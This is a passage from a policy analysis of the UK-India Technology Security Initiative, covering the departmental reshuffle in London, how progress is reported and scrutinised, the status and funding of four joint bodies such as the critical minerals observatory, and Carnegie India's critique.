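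The IANS report is good evidence that DBIST has replaced DSIT as the counterpart of India's science department, but weaker evidence of work under the TSI, which it does not mention. Space and nuclear energy are not among the TSI's seven fields, and neither minister announced a project in quantum or advanced materials.

Narayan's five-day visit to Mumbai and Delhi in December was more clearly connected to the TSI, because the Cabinet Office linked his announcements to it. These included the four company trials, which were chosen through a competition called the UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator. In one, Disseqt AI will work with the Indian financial company CRED on ways to stress-test and monitor AI agents. In another, Exception will try out agents for regulated industries with Infosys, one of India's largest IT companies. The two governments also launched a student hackathon with the Indian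 media company Eros Innovation.

During the visit Narayan spoke for both of his departments. In an interview in webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships*, he listed semiconductors, AI adoption and AI security as three priorities with India. DBIST is responsible for semiconductors, the Cabinet Office for AI security, and both for AI adoption. For example, the Cabinet Office announced the company trials, although AI in private business is part of his DBIST brief. For now MeitY can deal with Narayan on both AI and chips and leave him to coordinate between the departments in London. It would lose that single contact if a future prime minister gave his two jobs to different people.

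It is less clear which British body leads on telecoms. Business Standard's *COAI, British High Commission sign pact on AI, digital trust, connectivity* (2026) reports that the British High Commission in New Delhi signed a memorandum on 14 September with the Cellular Operators Association of India, which represents mobile networks. British and Indian experts will share knowledge on using AI to fight online fraud, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt, Indian mobile operators partner to tackle digital fraud*. The memorandum continues a subject from the earlier ministerial talks, but diplomats signed it with a trade association, so it does not show that DCMS has taken over DSIT's work with the Indian telecoms department.

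### The case for the change, and the warning

Burnham's government argues that technology is not a separate sector and that the people responsible for it should work alongside those responsible for growth. DBIST is meant to support inventions from basic research through to the growth of large companies, with help from the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. Greg Clark, a former Conservative business secretary, said the merger could break down silos, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet*. The government's argument fits Britain's new priority for the TSI, which is business engagement and growth.

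Onwurah agreed that spreading technology policy across government "has merit", but she was concerned that the receiving departments might be unable to give these subjects "the attention they need" (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Her committee had recently found that transferring the Government Digital Service to DSIT in July 2024 caused delays that, together with changing priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans.

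Dunlop makes the fuller case against abolition in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She concedes that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments, but argues that it had just got through the disruption of being set up and could look at AI alongside other technologies. Reorganising a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and she sees little reason to pay that again for a structure that mostly resembles the one before 2023.

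The overloading argument is the more serious one for the TSI. India was a small part of DSIT's work and is a smaller part of the work of DBIST and DCMS. Reynolds is responsible for all of British business and trade policy as well as science, and telecoms now shares ministers' attention with broadcasting, sport and online safety. The dialogues have no fixed dates, so a busy department can easily postpone them. The contacts with India in October and December show that ministers kept up the relationship through the upheaval, at least in science and AI.

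## How is delivery reported, and who checks it?

The Indian and British governments report on the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) through occasional statements, press releases and answers to questions in parliament. Neither appears to have published a regular progress report, a set of targets or an evaluation. When British MPs debated the TSI in April 2026, they mostly wanted it expanded and did not ask how the governments measure results.

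### What the governments publish

The most complete official list of results is probably the statement of 24 July 2025, the TSI's first anniversary. According to The Tribune, the governments counted these milestones:

- the £7 million telecoms research programme
- work between C-DOT, India's state telecoms research centre, and SONIC, a British laboratory that tests Open RAN equipment
- a conference on AI in Bengaluru in February 2025
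- the first phase of the critical minerals observatory
- a partnership between public health researchers on technology for women's health

They reported no milestones in semiconductors or quantum technology. For advanced materials, they promised to continue existing work on graphene and similar materials. Most of the list describes activity, such as holding a conference or allocating money, so it doesn't help much in judging whether networks are more secure or mineral supplies more reliable.

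Eleven weeks later, on 9 October, Modi and Starmer issued a joint statement. They expressed "happiness" at the establishment of an AI centre, a telecoms centre and a critical minerals guild, all of which were still aims in July. The UK Government text gives a sum only for the telecoms centre. The technology section of India's list of outcomes, on PMIndia, gives no sums.

The prime ministers also welcomed new partnerships in biotechnology, including one between the British DNA-sequencing company Oxford Nanopore and an Indian genetics institute. They did not mention the biotechnology accelerator that their governments had promised in July to explore. A regular report would show whether the two sides had dropped the idea or were still working on it.

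Ministerial press releases usually accompany a visit and cover a single project. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* has a short passage on the minerals observatory, between items on shipping and economic security. The Cabinet Office publicised the trials of British AI tools in the same way during Kanishka Narayan's visit in December 2026. These releases are useful for dates and names but rarely give updates on projects announced on earlier trips.

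In August 2025 an MP asked in a written question what progress the British government had made in unlocking investment through the TSI. Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025) records the reply from Chris Bryant, then a trade minister. His only example from the TSI was the £7 million telecoms programme. He then gave figures for Indian investment in general, including more than 6,000 jobs created in the previous year. In the April 2026 debate Narayan put the number of jobs at over 1,800. The two figures presumably measure different things, but neither minister said how many of the jobs, if any, were due to the TSI.

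The telecoms programme is one result that has been reported several times. The governments announced it at the launch in July 2024 and counted it again at the anniversary. Bryant cited it that September, and an MP raised it in the April 2026 debate. None of the three later accounts names a research project or a finding.

In a more informative briefing for applicants, EPSRC (2024), the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, offered £3.5 million with matched funding and expected to support three or four projects. The match would bring the total to £7 million, so this is very probably the same programme. UKRI's *£7 million UK-India telecoms research collaboration announced* adds that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, and India's Department of Science and Technology had already put over £50 million into joint research over 15 years.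 The programme looks like a continuation of that work.

The deputies' unpublished half-yearly reviews would be the obvious basis for a public progress report.

### The four joint bodies

Both governments now measure delivery largely by four joint bodies. The table gives the public information on each.

| Body | Who runs it | Money announced | Latest evidence of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Centre for AI | No host named | None found | Minister credited it with "several" projects in April 2026 |
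| Connectivity and Innovation Centre | UKRI and India's Department of Telecommunications | £24 million over four years | Officials signed the agreement in October 2025; no research awards found |
| Critical minerals observatory | University of Cambridge with partners in Dhanbad | £1.8 million for phase two; £1.2 million from India, possibly part of the same sum | Ministers launched the platform in June 2026 |
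| Critical minerals guild | No organiser named | None found | Roundtable in October 2025 |

The observatory has made the most progress. A research group at Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing leads it, and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay was an early partner. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strengthening UK-India ties on critical minerals* describes the observatory's purpose as mapping supply chains, assessing risks and finding opportunities for investment and recycling. Google Cloud supplies the computing platform.

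The second phase adds a "satellite campus" at the Indian School of Mines in Dhanbad, a mining centre in eastern India. The local partner is TEXMiN, a technology hub that India's Department of Science and Technology set up there. PSU Watch's *India and UK launch Critical Minerals Global Supply Chain Observatory* reports that Cambridge and TEXMiN demonstrated the platform at the launch on 4 June 2026. India's mines ministry expects the platform to warn of supply disruptions and provide market intelligence. The demonstration is good evidence that the platform exists, but the launch accounts do not name any company or ministry that has used it to make a decision.

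The Connectivity and Innovation Centre has the most money. It seems to be a funding programme rather than a single laboratory. UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India* says the money will pay for partnerships between research centres, work with industry and shared test facilities. EPSRC and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation, run the British side.

The centre covers AI in telecoms networks, cyber security, and connections by satellite or aircraft. The UK government says BT, Ericsson and Nokia plan to contribute to the research. The two governments describe the £24 million as a "combined initial" commitment without saying how they will split it. In April 2026, six months after the announcement, Narayan still described most of the centre's work in the future tense.

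The status of the Joint Centre for AI is the least clear. In the April debate, Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP who had secured it, said the governments had "agreed to establish" the centre. Narayan replied that they had already delivered several projects through it, in areas such as healthcare, energy and farming. No speaker names any of these projects in the Westminster Brief transcript. Both statements could be true if the centre is a label for a group of joint projects and has no premises or staff of its own. Until the governments name a host or a budget, it is safer to treat the centre as announced than as operating.

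The guild is meant to bring companies together on processing and recycling minerals and on financing the industry. Peter Kyle, then the business secretary, chaired a roundtable for it in Mumbai during Starmer's October 2025 visit. Six months later, Aldridge said the governments were still "establishing" the guild, while Narayan promised to consider its "collective feedback". The guild has probably met at least once, but there is no public list of members.

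### One project, five figures

In July 2025 the governments put the cost of the observatory's second phase at £1.8 million. In the debate on 28 April 2026, Aldridge said "nearly £2 million", a fair rounding, but Narayan then said £1.5 million. The next day Narayan corrected his figure in writing to £1.8 million, and Parallel Parliament carries the correction.

The correction settled the total but not who was paying. Cambridge had announced in August 2025 that iCEM, a mining centre belonging to the state-controlled Gujarat Mineral Development Corporation, would bring in £600,000. Cambridge's wording could mean that this money came on top of the £1.8 million. But a press release from the partners, which appears in Analytics Insight's *India-UK Technology Security Initiative Expands with £1.8 Million Boost* (2025), says the new investment "includes" the £600,000, which leaves £1.2 million without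 a named source.

In June 2026 the UK government announced that India would commit £1.2 million to the Dhanbad campus. No public document shows whether this is new money. It is most likely part of the original £1.8 million, announced again, because it exactly matches the part of that sum whose source was unknown, and the campus had been in the second phase from the start. If so, all the money publicly identified for the second phase comes from India, although the project is led from Cambridge and British ministers present it as a flagship. If the £1.2 million is new, the total is £3 million, and £1.2 million of the original sum still has no known source.

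News reports added to the confusion. Asianet Newsable's *UK must engage globally, can't use cancel culture*, a syndicated agency story, misreported India's contribution as "1.2 million Euros".

The dates are nearly as hard to follow as the money, and anyone counting announcements could mistake this one project for three or four. The governments announced the second phase in July 2025, and the prime ministers announced it again in October. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Prime Minister’s visit to India highlights Cambridge-led UK–India collaboration on critical minerals* calls the October announcement the launch of the phase, and reports that the partners signed a letter of intent for the Dhanbad campus on the same visit. The partners signed a research agreement in March 2026, and ministers launched the observatory in June.

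### Scrutiny in the two parliaments

The debate of 28 April 2026 took place in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs discuss subjects without deciding policy. Aldridge praised the TSI as "already delivering" and called for its benefits to reach towns like his own, Weston-super-Mare. Jim Shannon, from Northern Ireland, asked whether firms there could take part in the telecoms programme and the new telecoms centre. Narayan said there would be opportunities for Belfast. Shannon also raised student exchanges, and other MPs raised government procurement and human rights in Kashmir.

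No MP asked whether the deputies' reviews had taken place, who ran the AI centre or what the governments would count as success. The MPs had some reason to be gentle. Aldridge said Indian officials had told visiting members that support from both main British parties reassured them that Britain was a reliable partner.

The debate still produced information that had not appeared in press releases. Narayan told MPs about the AI centre's projects and about a British biotechnology delegation to Mumbai and Hyderabad in February. The correction also supports the case for parliamentary scrutiny. British ministers are expected to correct errors they make in Parliament on the public record, while a mistake in a press release can easily go unnoticed.

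The Business and Trade Committee, of which Aldridge is a member, could go further than a debate, because select committees question witnesses and publish findings to which the government normally responds. The committee was conducting an inquiry into trade with India, which covers the much larger free trade agreement as well as the TSI. In March 2026, members visited India and discussed the TSI with officials from both governments. In separate evidence on critical minerals, companies urged the committee to press for more diplomacy on supplies.

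The available examples from India's Parliament are written questions, and the answers disclose even less. On 2 August 2024, nine days after the launch, a member of the lower house asked whether the two countries had discussed a new strategic partnership. The Ministry of External Affairs' answer, *New Strategic Partnership Between India and UK* (2024), mentions David Lammy's visit but not the initiative he announced during it.

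In March 2025, S. Niranjan Reddy asked a more pointed question in the upper house, about whether India's technology partnerships had led to any transfer of technology. In the reply, *Strategic Technology Partnerships* (India's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2025), the science minister, Jitendra Singh, listed the TSI among more than a dozen arrangements. He said that "efforts are being made" to gain access to technology, but gave no example of a transfer from Britain or anywhere else. Both questions were "unstarred", which means they receive a written reply and the member cannot follow up in the chamber.

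### Industry and universities

The founders promised a channel for industry and academia to help shape the TSI. In practice there are several separate channels. techUK took part in two UK-India working groups on responsible AI before the launch, and later organised the industry roundtable held alongside the deputies' first review. Nasscom's UK Technology Advisory Council, formed in June 2026, gives "structured inputs" to the Indian High Commission in London. IANS reports that the council is meant to support the two governments' work on AI, make business between the countries easier and help double bilateral trade.

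These groups can usefully tell officials about a licensing delay or a shortage of skilled staff. They are less suited to checking whether the TSI works, because their members hope to gain business from it. Nasscom launched its council alongside a report that large Indian technology firms support more than 35,000 jobs in Britain, a figure that helps its members' case with the British government.

The universities have a similar conflict of interest. Cambridge leads the observatory and is also one of the main sources of information about it. Even so, Cambridge and its partners have explained the funding more clearly than ministers have.

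### Carnegie India's criticism

The most detailed independent assessment is still the one Chaudhuri and colleagues published for Carnegie India in May 2025. They argued that the TSI should be more strategic, meaning that the governments should use the NSAs' authority to remove obstacles and back a few very ambitious projects, while ordinary research partnerships carried on as before. Otherwise, they warned, the TSI could become "yet another science-and-technology bridge" like those both countries already have with others.

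One project they had in mind was gene editing inside the patient's body, which could lead to a cure for sickle cell disease. Another was a new generation of chips made from graphene and other atomically thin materials, drawing on laboratories in Bangalore and Manchester. They reasoned that Britain is strong in research but weak at large-scale manufacturing, while India has factories and a large market but spends less on research. They also thought a clearly defined project would be easier to get through export controls.

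Later developments have addressed some of this criticism. The paper called for clear political support, and within five months the two prime ministers had endorsed the TSI twice. It proposed a dialogue on strategic trade, and the foreign ministries held one in June 2025. It also called for closer links with India's national technology programmes. When the observatory was launched, the Indian minister said it would advance the National Critical Mineral Mission, one of the three programmes named in the paper.

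Two other proposals have had a partial response. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested an annual summit with funded challenges to connect start-ups and investors. In October 2025 UKRI announced InnoXchange, a programme of exchanges between start-ups and business incubators in the two countries, although it did not present this as part of the TSI. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommended two "catapults" in India, modelled on the British centres that help companies turn research into products. Indian biotechnology institutes have an agreement with the Centre for Process Innovation, part of Britain's catapult network, but no plan for a catapult in India has been announced.

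Chaudhuri and colleagues still look right on their main point. The governments' lists of achievements consist mainly of research grants, conferences, a data platform and partnerships between institutions. Neither the gene-editing project nor the graphene chips appear in them. Even the TSI's largest project, the telecoms centre, began at an administrative level. A deputy director from DSIT and a deputy director general from India's telecoms department signed the agreement, according to Outlook Business' *India, UK Sign Pact to Set Up Joint Innovation Centre for Telecom* (2025).

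The telecoms centre is the governments' best evidence that the initiative is strategic. According to the UK government notice, the centre's four years of funding coincide with the period in which engineers and companies will settle the technical basis of 6G. Part of the money will support joint work on international standards. Those standards affect which companies' equipment the world's networks can use, so success in shaping them would clearly be strategic. The observatory also has a strategic purpose, since China dominates the refining of many critical minerals. But the observatory can only show where supplies are vulnerable, and governments or companies would still have to pay for new mines and refineries.

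Lack of money is the main obstacle to more ambitious projects. The telecoms centre's £24 million comes to £6 million a year from the two governments combined, while India alone had allocated $8.8 billion to its semiconductor programme by May 2025. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested that charities and research funders could help pay for larger projects, but a joint attempt to develop a new kind of chip would almost certainly need a budget from the two governments.
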